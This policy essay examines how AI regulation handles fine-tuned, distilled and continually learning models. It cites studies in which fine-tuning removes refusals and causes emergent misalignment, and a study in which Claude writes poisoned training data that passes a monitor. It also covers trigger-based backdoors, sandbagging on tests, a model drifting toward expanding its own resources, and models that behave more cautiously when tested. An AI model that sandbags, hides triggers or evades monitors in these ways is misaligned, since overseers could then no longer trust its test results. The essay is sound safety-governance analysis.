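Take a teacher with 1 trillion parameters that writes 1 trillion tokens for a student with 8 billion parameters. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, so the teacher uses

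2 × 10¹² × 10¹² = 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Training the student takes 4.8 × 10²² FLOP. The total is about a fifth of the EU threshold, even if training the teacher took 10²⁶ FLOP. For the lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP, the Commission counts only the compute that directly updates the student's parameters, so the student may not count as a general-purpose model unless its abilities are unusually broad.

New York originally tried to close this gap. As signed in December 2025, the RAISE Act also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute cost more than $5 million, according to A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. But the final version adopted California's definition of covered models, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. An analysis on JD Supra found that the California law doesn't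 explicitly cover distilled models, so New York appears to have dropped its coverage of them.

Reinforcement learning can also add a lot of ability with little compute. According to *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025), the extra training that teaches a model to reason at length is sometimes "extremely sample- and compute-efficient". If the 70-billion-parameter model makes 100 attempts at each of 10,000 problems and writes 10,000 tokens per attempt, it generates 10 billion tokens. Generating them takes 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, and training on all of them takes another 4.2 × 10²¹. In total, a modifier would have used about 1/375 of the compute needed to reach the one-third line.

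Heavier computation at run time, also called inference, poses a more basic problem because it may involve no extra training. A user can have a model reason for longer, or generate many answers and pick the best. Ansari (2026) found in *Beyond Training* that the EU and American thresholds all ignore such computation. Ansari suggests that a capability requiring 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers at once might need only 10²⁴ in one that computes much more at run time. These figures are illustrative rather than measured, but a hundredfold difference would take a model from the American threshold to well below the European one.

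According to *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), many techniques for using run-time compute still stopped helping after a certain point in March 2025, however much compute the user added. Going further required substantial research, so someone with an old model and a large budget could not reach the frontier just by buying more compute. The paper suggests a second, lower threshold, perhaps 10²⁴ FLOP, for models trained to make good use of run-time compute. That would cover the 70-billion-parameter model if it had such training. But if most new models have it, the lower figure effectively becomes the main threshold and covers far more developers than legislators intended.

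### Other ways to decide who is covered

An alternative is to regulate models by what they can do. The AI Act already does this in principle, because the 10²⁵ threshold only creates a presumption about capability. A provider can present evidence that its model is less capable than the leading ones, and the Commission can designate a smaller model that is equally capable or has an equivalent impact. The Commission does not accept safeguards as a reason for exemption, which makes sense because someone who modifies the model may easily remove them.

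A rule based on capability requires testing, and the regulator has to decide which models to test before it knows which are capable. A dangerous model can fall below the threshold if the tests fail to bring out its full capabilities. The EU's threshold is also relative to the most advanced models, so it rises as they improve. A model that could help somebody make a biological weapon might therefore stop qualifying as "high-impact" once more advanced models overtook it, even though it would be just as dangerous.

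Developer size is much easier to check. California and New York reserve their heaviest duties for frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's law originally used spending on compute, but legislators switched to revenue to match California, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Revenue is a reasonable guide to whether a developer can afford a compliance department, but it is a poor measure of danger. Because both laws use revenue from the previous calendar year, a start-up with rich investors and few customers could train a frontier model without facing the heaviest duties.

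The number of users indicates how many people a faulty model could affect. This matters for harms such as bad medical advice, and the EU's definition of systemic risk refers to a model's "reach". But the number is available only after release, and nobody can count the users of a model that people run on their own computers. A model could also do enormous harm with few users, for example by helping one small group build a weapon.

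A change of intended use can matter even when nobody retrains the model. If a company uses a customer-service model to decide which patients see a doctor first, it adds no training compute, but the old tests no longer cover the main risk. Under EU product law, which the Commission quotes in its guidelines, a product may count as new after important changes meant to alter its "original performance, purpose or type". This rule suits a product with a declared purpose better than a general-purpose model, which has thousands of uses. It also depends on people being honest about what they intend, and somebody who removes a model's refusals to write malware will not announce a new purpose.

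| Trigger | When the figure or fact is available | Important cases it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | Small modifications, distilled models and heavy run-time computation |
| Capability | After testing | Models that nobody tests, or that testers fail to push hard enough |
| Developer revenue | After the financial year ends | Dangerous models from small firms |
| Number of users | After release | Rare but catastrophic misuse, and privately run copies |
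| Change of intended use | When the user declares it | Undeclared uses and new dangers within the old use |

### Compute as a first filter

The critics differ over how much of the compute approach to keep. Sara Hooker, whose work Ansari cites, argues that the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable, and that more compute does not always mean more risk. Other researchers in Ansari's review defend thresholds as practical but also want capability tests and monitoring after release. Ansari agrees with them, calling compute a useful "pre-screen" that is insufficient on its own.

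That defence is convincing for new models. A compute threshold lets the great majority of developers see from a simple calculation that the strictest duties don't apply to them, and gives a regulator advance notice of the largest runs. The regulator can then correct some of the threshold's errors by testing models, exempting a large but unimpressive one or designating a small but capable one. It also has to look for capable models below the threshold, since the developer of an unusually efficient model may have no duty to report it.

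Compute is much less useful as a filter for modifications than for new models, because the amount used in a modification indicates too little about what changed. A threshold for new models can be wrong by a factor of ten and still cover many of the most capable systems. But the one-third threshold for modifications would have to be 5,000 times lower to cover the fine-tuning example above, and it would then also cover a great many harmless projects.

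A better rule might use compute only to identify the original model and attach a light duty to modified versions, however little training they involved. The duty could depend on whether the modifier changed the model's weights, removed a safeguard or gave it a new use. Under this rule, a company that fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter model on 1 billion tokens might have to run a short set of safety tests, without taking on all the duties of the company that trained it on 15 trillion. Williams and colleagues, also cited by Ansari, argue that governments should try voluntary guidance and duties on the original developers before regulating modifiers directly. But an original developer cannot monitor what others do with published weights, so duties on developers alone would leave those modifications uncovered.

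## What fine-tuning does to a model that has passed its tests

Most fine-tuning uses far too little compute to create any legal duty, so for many modified models the only safety tests are those the original developer ran on the parent model. How far those results apply to the modified model depends on what the tests measured, because fine-tuning can greatly change a model's behaviour while barely changing its capabilities.

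### Refusals after ordinary fine-tuning

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) found that fine-tuning on ten harmful examples was enough to make OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo comply with harmful requests. Harmless data also weakened refusals, though less. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama 2 both gave more harmful answers after training on Alpaca or Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions with answers.

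Two years later, *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) examined how repeatable such findings are. The researchers, at Canada's National Research Council, fine-tuned two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on versions of Alpaca and Dolly without any safety-related questions. Each run made five passes through the data, saving a checkpoint after each. They did each run five times, changing only the random seed, which fixes chance elements of training such as the order of the examples. These runs produced 100 checkpoints, and a further experiment produced 50. The researchers gave each checkpoint 440 unsafe requests, and an automatic judge counted how many it fulfilled.

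Fine-tuning on the two data sets raised that count in every case, but the size of the rise depended on details that few developers would think to report. After four passes through Dolly, Llama fulfilled 73 per cent of the requests with one seed and 82 per cent with another. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7, which makes a model's choice of words more random, made Llama's average result worse but had no clear effect on Mistral's. Longer training either increased the harm or left it at the same raised level. Even repeated tests of one checkpoint gave different results, and these generally varied more for fine-tuned models than for the original models.

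A firm that fine-tunes a model once and tests it once can't tell whether a good result was luck. Repeating a borderline test until the model passes doesn't make the model any safer.

In a further experiment, Llama fulfilled far fewer unsafe requests after training on its own answers to the same questions than after training on the original answers. The damage therefore seems to come mainly from new content in the data, and much less from the training process.

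Larger and newer models show the same weakness. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters on only harmless data, producing 138 versions. Most of the versions used LoRA, which saves computation by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. In 84 of the 138, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points.

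The rise in harmful compliance depended heavily on the type of data. With LoRA, the Alpaca and Dolly datasets each raised it by a median of 22 points, and a set of coding instructions raised it by 15. School maths problems and medical exam questions mostly changed it by only a few points, although the maths problems raised it by 23 to 35 points in one model, OLMo-2-13B. Fine-tuning all the weights instead of using LoRA raised compliance more. Two models that had complied with 0.7 and 3.1 per cent of harmful requests complied with between 41 and 84 per cent afterwards.

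Each of these versions was trained on 1,600 examples. At 100 tokens per example, that is 160,000 tokens, about one 30-millionth of the EU's one-third threshold for the 70-billion-parameter model.

Cao and colleagues also tested whether the fine-tuned models could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones. For each parent model, they built a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity, and applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the end of the user's request, the probes still separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in all 138 versions. But at the last step before the answer begins, the separation had fallen to a median of 38 per cent of its original value in the versions that refused less, and 87 per cent in the others. The models still contain the information that a request is harmful, but it leads to a refusal less reliably.

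In *SafeTune*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) measured refusals on seven benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) before and after harmless fine-tuning. The table shows each parent model's average refusal rate and the change in percentage points after training on each kind of data.

| Model | Parent's refusal rate | Maths | Code | Dolly | Medical | Legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.3% | −2.8 | −29.2 | −39.9 | −23.8 | −28.4 |
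| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.1% | −5.6 | −64.5 | −44.2 | −15.7 | −35.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 70.1% | 0.0 | −22.9 | −26.4 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.5% | −4.6 | −0.3 | −31.1 | Not tested | Not tested |

Each figure comes from a single training run, so small differences mean little. But the same coding data lowered one model's score by 64.5 points and another's by almost nothing, so a regulator can't predict the damage from the subject of the training data alone. The choice of benchmark can also reverse the conclusion about a model's safety. The medical version of Llama-3.1-8B refused 80 per cent of the harmful requests on one benchmark and 22 per cent on another.

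Specialised training can make a model safer. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that safety improved consistently in the UltraMedical models but worsened in three other medical families, Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe.

A general refusal test can also miss failures that matter for the model's new use. Seth and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 1,035 loan decisions, and its refusal rate for ordinary harmful requests fell by only four percentage points, from 91.5 to 87.5 per cent. But on adversarial questions about fair lending, the share of answers that used attributes such as sex or religion to justify a decision rose from 67 to 96 per cent. The original model already did poorly on these questions, which its general refusal rate did not show.

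### Misbehaviour beyond the training topic

Training a model to behave badly in one narrow area can make it behave badly in others, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues discovered it when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code and the model gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues, 2026) found the same effect under other conditions, including reinforcement learning on reasoning models.

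*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo et al., 2026) offers an explanation. A model could learn to give bad answers only on the training topic, but general misalignment fits the training data better and is more robust to small changes in the model, so training tends to produce it.

Researchers disagree about how common the effect is. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, and mainly in families with more than 200 billion parameters. Stopping the training earlier avoided it in most cases and kept over 90 per cent of the performance on the intended task. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that the effect depends on seemingly minor features of the data. Misaligned models appeared to recover after training on a few good examples, largely because the good and bad answers differed in length. After the researchers evened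 out the lengths, the models went through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

The effect is real, but nobody can yet reliably predict which models will show it. A regulator also shouldn't exempt small models. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) trained two models with only 8 and 9 billion parameters on subtly harmful medical advice. This clearly shifted both models, which became more likely to take options that would expand their own resources or role.

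Kaplan's most useful result for testers is that one model became much more harmful when its reasoning, the step-by-step working that some models do before they answer, was switched off. After training on medical advice that was three-quarters harmful, Qwen3.5-9B gave harmful answers to 2 per cent of new medical questions with reasoning on and 42 per cent with it off. Operators often shorten reasoning or switch it off to save time and money, so a model can pass its test and then behave much worse in use without any further training. Kaplan tested only one reasoning model, but testers can easily check both settings.

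Attempts to prevent misalignment can also hide it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) studied three common remedies: mixing in harmless data, training on good behaviour afterwards, and asking for the bad behaviour during training so that the model links it to the request. After each, models could pass standard tests but still misbehave when a prompt resembled the original bad data.

### Training data that passes screening

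Two studies from late 2026 suggest that an authority can't avoid these problems just by inspecting the training data instead of the model.

In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (2026), Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues told Anthropic's Claude to write training data that would misalign a small research model while passing a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses. Given enough attempts, Claude succeeded, mostly with fiction and role-play. The test deliberately favoured Claude by letting it practise against the monitor. An outside attacker might not have that access, and Anthropic has other defences.

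Clean data can also make bad data more harmful. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a model on examples of gaming a test, and it gave misaligned answers about 7 per cent of the time, close to the untrained model's rate. When they mixed such examples with clean ones, the rate rose to 16 per cent under one particular instruction but did not change under an ordinary one. In a harmless demonstration, 5,000 tainted examples alone never made a model answer in German. After the researchers added 100,000 clean examples, the model answered in German 72 per cent of the time when the prompt contained a certain name, and never otherwise.

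Clarke and colleagues think the contrast with clean examples helps the model connect the behaviour with the name or instruction that triggers it. A screener who trains a trial model on each batch of data separately could therefore approve two batches that do harm together. Testing the finished model avoids that mistake but will still miss the behaviour unless the test includes the trigger. The experiments used small models and data built for the purpose, so they don't show how often this happens by accident.

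### How many prompts a test needs

Suppose a parent model gives harmful responses to 2 per cent of test prompts, and a regulator wants to know whether a fine-tuned version does so for 4 per cent. A common standard is 80 per cent power at the 5 per cent significance level. A test that meets this standard should detect a true difference of that size four times out of five. If the two models don't differ, it should wrongly report a difference only one time in twenty.

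To meet this standard, the true difference must be at least 2.8 standard errors, the rule Kaplan uses. (The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the 5 per cent level, and 0.84, for the 80 per cent power.) With n prompts for each model, the standard error of the difference is

√((0.02 × 0.98 + 0.04 × 0.96) / n) = √(0.058 / n)

Setting 2.8 of these equal to the two-point difference gives

n = 2.8² × 0.058 / 0.02² ≈ 1,140 prompts per model

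Many published tests are much smaller. The Canadian study used 440 prompts, and with that many, the harmful rate would have to rise from 2 to about 5.6 per cent for the test to detect it reliably. Kaplan's set of 35 harmful requests could detect only changes of 11 to 23 points. A report of "no significant change" from such a small test means little unless it also states how large a change the test could have missed.

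Testing both models on the same prompts can reduce the number needed. In the best case, every prompt that drew a harmful answer from the parent also draws one from the fine-tuned version, and about 380 prompts are enough. Rewording questions doesn't help nearly as much, because a model tends to answer all the wordings alike. Kaplan wrote six versions of each question and counted the six as one question in the statistics.

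The judge's mistakes matter when harmful answers are rare. If an automatic judge wrongly marks 1 per cent of safe answers as harmful, true rates of 2 and 4 per cent will appear as about 3 and 5 per cent. The gap is almost unchanged, but the extra noise raises the number of prompts needed to detect it to about 1,500.

None of these figures includes variation between training seeds. This omission matters if the firm wants one test to cover every model it makes with the same recipe, or next month's retrained version. It doesn't affect a regulator that tests the exact checkpoint the firm will deploy and draws conclusions only about that one.

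In the experiments by Cao and colleagues, three runs with the same model and data differed by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26. A typical range of 5 points among three runs suggests a standard deviation of about 3. If a firm trains only one version, the smallest rise over the parent that it can reliably attribute to the recipe is therefore

2.8 × 3 = 8.4 points

however many prompts it uses. Four training runs would halve this to 4.2 points. The variation is probably smaller when the harmful rate is close to 2 per cent, but a firm can't measure it from a single run.

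### What fine-tuning and tools add to capability

A model's capability results carry over to its fine-tuned version much better than its refusal results do. Seth and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on 8,000 conversations between patients and doctors. Its refusal rate on one benchmark fell from 87.0 to 57.5 per cent, but its score on medical exam questions barely changed, from 52.5 to 50.6 per cent. Fine-tuning can still improve a specialised skill, as it did for the loan model, whose score for decision quality rose from 0.341 to 0.524.

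A model's refusals can hide abilities it already has, so a regulator may miss them. Before publishing the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI examined whether attackers could fine-tune the model to reach "High" capability in biology, chemistry or hacking, according to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). In biology, "High" means giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The company also examined whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

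To answer these questions, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, acted as a skilled attacker with a computing budget in the millions of dollars. They first trained the model to stop refusing, which brought refusals close to zero without harming its general abilities. They then trained it on biology with a web browser and on hacking challenges.

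Fine-tuning substantially improved the model's biology results. On one set of questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it always refused, while the fine-tuned version scored above the expert baseline of about 20 per cent. Across the biology tests, part of the improvement came from removing refusals and the rest from greater skill. The fine-tuned model was still worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. In outside tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3, a closed OpenAI model, and 3 to 5 points higher than an open Chinese model, DeepSeek R1-0528, with a browser.

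Hacking scores hardly changed. The original model had never refused those tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and browsing helped the model make progress only 4 per cent of the time. Other methods, such as training on successful solutions and choosing the best of several proposed actions, added no more than four points. Most failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management. Allowing repeated attempts would help, but Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve 75 per cent of them.

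In this test, fine-tuning and tools helped most where refusals or missing information had limited the model's performance. OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that even the fine-tuned versions did not reach "High" capability. On most of the biology tests, another open model already scored about as well as gpt-oss.

These conclusions apply to one model from August 2025, and models have advanced a lot since then. OpenAI was also judging its own product. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they had limited training data and used simple tools, so a real attacker might get more out of the model. They also warn that many releases together could make dangerous capabilities widely available, even if each adds only a little.

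Still, a worst-case test is much more informative than a test of the released model alone. The attack it simulates could easily stay below the legal thresholds. If a chip costs $2 an hour, $1 million buys 500,000 chip-hours. At the rate in the earlier examples, those hours provide about 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, well below the EU's threshold for the 70-billion-parameter model.

### Safeguards against weakened refusals

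Firms have several ways to preserve a model's refusals. After harmless fine-tuning with *RefusalGuard* (2026), a modified training method, Llama-3.1-8B still refused about 95 per cent of harmful requests, compared with 61 to 66 per cent after ordinary LoRA training. The model trained with RefusalGuard did slightly worse on the intended task.

Repairs after training can be quick. In the clinical example, the SafeMerge method took about four seconds to raise the refusal rate from 57.5 to 72.0 per cent, still well below the parent model's 87.0. Another method raised the worst coding model's average refusal rate from 13.6 to 99.1 per cent. Its parent model's rate was only 78.1, so someone would need to check whether the repaired model now refuses harmless requests too. Seth and colleagues found that too strong a repair could weaken both the model's refusals and its medical ability.

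All these methods work only if whoever fine-tunes the model cooperates. A safeguard for published weights has to withstand deliberate attempts to remove it, and results on this are poor. In the *SafeTune* comparison, several protective methods, including one designed to resist tampering, were barely better than ordinary fine-tuning, even when the data was harmless.

Developers can also leave dangerous knowledge out of the original training data, so that later fine-tuning has less to recover. OpenAI filtered hazardous biology from the data for gpt-oss and roughly halved several other biology data sets. But Wallace and colleagues found that, once gpt-oss no longer refused requests, it did about as well in biology as an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been halved. They cite O'Brien and colleagues, who argue that filtering can build in tamper-resistant safeguards,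 so stricter filtering may work better.

A developer that keeps the weights private has more control. When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's online service, the model became less harmful. They infer that OpenAI had added safeguards, though outsiders can't see what these are or check that they are still in place.

### What a regulator can infer from the parent

The most dangerous change is deliberately removing refusals from a model that already has dangerous capabilities. This is cheap and reliable, and anyone with the weights can do it. Training on harmful material is also a serious risk, even if it covers a single topic, because the effects can spread beyond that topic and standard tests may miss them. When the training data is harmless, fine-tuning all the weights on broad instructions has done the most damage. Training on maths problems has usually done little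 damage, but the OLMo result shows that a regulator can't simply exempt it.

When assessing capability, a regulator should assume that someone can modify the model to remove all its refusals without losing any of its abilities. The developer's worst-case test is therefore the most useful evidence. If the developer tested only the released model, a low score may just mean that the model refused to answer.

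A parent model's refusal rate is a poor guide to how often any particular fine-tuned version will refuse. One parent in the study by Cao and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B, complied with 0.7 per cent of harmful requests, while its fine-tuned versions, all trained on harmless data, complied with anywhere from 0.3 to 84.4 per cent.

A developer could make the parent's results more informative by running a standard set of trial fine-tunes and publishing the range of outcomes. Fine-tuning affects some parents more than others. With the same five data sets and three seeds, it substantially weakened refusals in 4 of 15 versions of Gemma-3-12B and 10 of 15 versions of OLMo-2-13B. The range would help customers choose a sturdier parent and help a regulator decide which families to examine first. Someone would still have to test a particular customer's model to find out where it falls in that range.

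## How often models should be tested again

A safety test result applies to one version of a model, working with particular tools and tested with the best methods the testers had at the time. The result becomes less reliable as any of these changes. Companies and legislators tie new tests to a fixed schedule, added compute, measured capability, or events such as giving the model a new tool.

### Four kinds of retest trigger

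Retesting on a fixed schedule is the easiest requirement to enforce, because a regulator only needs to know the date of the last test. It also catches gradual changes that nobody noticed. But a developer on a six-month schedule could release a much stronger model a month after one test and not have to test it for another five months.

A compute trigger requires a new test when training has used a set multiple of the compute used to train the last tested model. Developers usually state the trigger in effective compute, which counts better training methods as if they were extra compute. If a new method reaches the same ability with half the compute, a given amount of raw compute counts as twice as much. An auditor can check raw compute against logs and cloud bills, but has to rely largely on the developer's estimate of how much its methods improved.

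With a capability trigger, a high score on a quick test leads to a thorough one. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking. Two weeks later, after more evaluations, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that it did. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. A capability trigger can catch a dangerous skill whatever caused it, but only if somebody tests for that skill. A model may also do worse on a test than it could, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) proposes that testers either find a method that overcomes sandbagging or assume a cautious upper limit on the model's ability.

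Events that can trigger a new test include new tools, new groups of users, incidents and new elicitation methods. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) gives an imaginary example in which staff find a much more effective way to prompt a model. They now forecast that hacking ability will reach the critical level within six months, and they ask for an urgent review. An event can trigger a new test within days, but only if somebody notices and reports it.

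| Trigger | What it catches | What it misses | Who can verify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar | Slow or unreported changes | Sudden changes between dates | Anyone who knows the test dates |
| Added compute | Large training updates | Small fine-tunes, new tools, longer reasoning | An auditor with training logs and cloud bills |
| Measured capability | Gains from any cause | Untested skills, sandbagging, weakened refusals | The developer, or an outside tester with access |
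| Event | New tools, users, incidents and methods | Gradual drift and events nobody reports | The public for published weights or methods, otherwise mostly the developer's staff |

Outside testers can verify a capability trigger only if they can examine the same model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that repeating a developer's test may require a nearly identical version of the model and a full record of the original procedure, which are often hard to get. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations would work inside the company, which should make such checks easier. One of them, the nonprofit METR, also has staff embedded at Anthropic.

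### Calculating the interval

Suppose the last test measured a model's capability as C, and the level that would require stronger safeguards is M times higher. If capability doubles every d months, then after t months it is C × 2^(t/d). It reaches the danger level when

2^(t/d) = M, or t = d × log₂(M)

The logarithm is the number of doublings left. If testing and responding to the result take r months, the next test must start within

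d × log₂(M) − r

months of the last one. With M = 4, two doublings remain. If each takes four months and the test and response take two, the developer has 4 × 2 − 2 = 6 months.

METR measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete by how long those tasks would take a skilled person. In its January 2026 update, METR estimated that this length has doubled about every 131 days, or 4.3 months, since 2023, which gives a retesting interval of 6.6 months.

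That doubling time may already be too long. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites METR's task-length data as evidence that improvement is accelerating. METR reported in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). METR's older trend may include some of this acceleration. But if the doubling time has since halved to about 2.2 months, the interval shrinks by about two thirds, to 2.3 months, because testing and response still take two months.

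The table shows the interval in months for different margins, with r = 2.

| Doubling time (months) | M = 2 | M = 4 | M = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 5 | 12 | 19 |
| 4.3 | 2.3 | 6.6 | 10.9 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

If the result is zero, the developer has to begin the next test as soon as the last one ends. If it is negative, even that would be too late, so the developer has to either build the safeguards before it knows whether it needs them, which shortens r, or stop advancing the model until the safeguards are ready.

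The formula assumes smooth growth, but a developer's models improve in jumps. The doubling time should also be that of the dangerous skill, and METR's figure may be wrong for biology because its tasks are mainly about software. For a single model whose weights don't change, d is instead the time users take to learn how to get twice as much out of it, which may be much longer.

The safety margin is the hardest number to determine. Anthropic's first safety policy, from 2023, called for a sixfold buffer of effective compute below the danger level and a test at every fourfold increase, which left a factor of 1.5 to spare. Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure in 2024 because, according to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the science of evaluation was not mature enough to predict precisely how large a buffer should be.

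A weak test makes the margin look larger than it is. If better prompting would have shown twice the measured ability, M is really 2 instead of 4, and the interval falls from six months to two. A cautious regulator could allow for this by subtracting one doubling from the developer's estimate of the margin.

### The schedules that companies and laws use

Anthropic's 2023 policy required a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or three months of improvements made after the main training. In October 2024 the company extended the three-month interval to six months, after finding that the shorter cycle forced staff to prioritize frequent tests over more comprehensive ones and better methods.

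A February 2026 rewrite replaced this schedule with Risk Reports every three to six months. These cover all the models Anthropic offers the public, and internal models that pose significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than the models in earlier reports. Anthropic also promises a separate analysis when it publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than any it has analysed. Since July 2026, a Risk Report may describe the situation up to 30 days before publication. If reports are six months apart, the latest could therefore be seven months out of date just before the next appears.

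OpenAI's 2023 framework called for evaluations whenever effective compute more than doubled or researchers made a major algorithmic breakthrough, and for monthly internal reports. The April 2025 version dropped both the compute multiple and the monthly report. It covers every new frontier model, substantially more capable agents (even those used only inside the company), and major changes to how people can use an existing model, such as allowing fine-tuning or releasing the weights. OpenAI explained that advances in reasoning could now produce new abilities with less training. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising the framework again.

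In its first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. In the February 2025 version, the company dropped both figures and said only that it intended to test its most powerful models regularly.

In an example from Anthropic's current policy, compute and training efficiency each triple in a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. At that rate, it would reach OpenAI's old twofold trigger in 3.8 months, Anthropic's fourfold trigger in 7.6 and Google DeepMind's sixfold trigger in 9.8. If progress were twice as fast, effective compute would grow 81-fold in a year and each of these times would halve. Compute triggers therefore lead to more frequent testing when progress speeds up, which a fixed six-month deadline does not.

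The EU's main schedule is in the safety chapter of the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The Code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must update their safety reports on their most capable models at least every six months. They can skip an update if the model hasn't changed, if a more capable one is due within a month, or if the model is at least as safe as one already assessed. They must also update a report if they have reason to think their case for the model's safety no longer holds, for example after a serious incident or a change in the model's tools. If they plan to change the model in a way that undermines that case, they must finish the update before offering the changed version.

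California's SB 53 sets deadlines for reports and leaves the frequency of tests to developers. Large frontier developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they propose. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

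| Source | Schedule | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Fourfold effective compute or three months | Three months became six in October 2024 |
| Anthropic, 2024 | Fourfold effective compute or six months | Replaced in February 2026 |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Risk Report every three to six months, plus separate analyses | Current |
| OpenAI, 2023 | More than twofold effective compute or a major breakthrough | Absent from the 2025 version |
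| OpenAI, 2025 | New models, agents and major changes in use | Under revision in August 2026 |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | Sixfold effective compute and three months of fine-tuning progress | Dropped in February 2025 |
| EU Code of Practice | Report update at least every six months, with exceptions, and after certain events | Current |
| California SB 53 | Internal-use summary every three months or on an agreed schedule | Current |

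At METR's 4.3-month doubling time, and if the response takes two months, a six-month interval is adequate when the last test left a fourfold margin but far too long when it left a twofold one. The law should therefore set a maximum interval and require developers whose last test left a small margin to test sooner.

### Models used before release

A testing schedule that starts at release misses the period when only the developer's staff can use a model. During that time, someone could steal the model, or it could sabotage the company's work or help build its successor. One of OpenAI's signs of "Critical" self-improvement is several months of progress at five times the 2024 speed, with each generation taking perhaps four weeks. At that speed, about six generations would pass between tests six months apart. Government tests shortly before release, such as those under the voluntary US framework,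 would also come too late to stop one generation from helping to build the next.

Anthropic promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones. The longer the company takes to decide this, the later the analysis is due. A trigger based on first use would be easier to check. For example, a test could be due before staff let a model run research on its own or give it access to the systems that train other models.

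A waiting period leaves time to test a model again before it helps build the next one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed legislation that would include "speed limits" to prevent AI from fully automating its own improvement. He recommended a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build its successor. Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days, which it may lengthen.

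Fourteen days is shorter than the 30 that Anthropic allows itself to analyze a riskier internal model, and the 30 it gives external reviewers to comment on a Risk Report. A model could therefore start improving its successor before anyone has published an assessment of the first model. A 60-day wait would be just long enough for the two months of testing and response in the formula.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day offer inadequate and imagines six more generations of Claude once self-improvement takes off. Six such waits would add only 84 days, compared with 360 to 540 under Amodei's own recommendation. The short wait has some value because it prevents a new model from being used immediately to develop its successor. Anthropic also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. According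 to The Straits Times, the delay helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

### Models that learn from their users

Developers normally freeze a model's weights before testing it, so customers use the same version that passed. With continual learning, the weights would keep changing as people used the model. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) gives the example of a coding assistant that learns whenever a user accepts or corrects its suggestions. Security researchers might teach it how to exploit software flaws by discussing their work with it. Many users who object to a refusal have a legitimate purpose, so the assistant might learn to give in whenever somebody objects. It could also learn to behave more cautiously when a question looks like part of a test.

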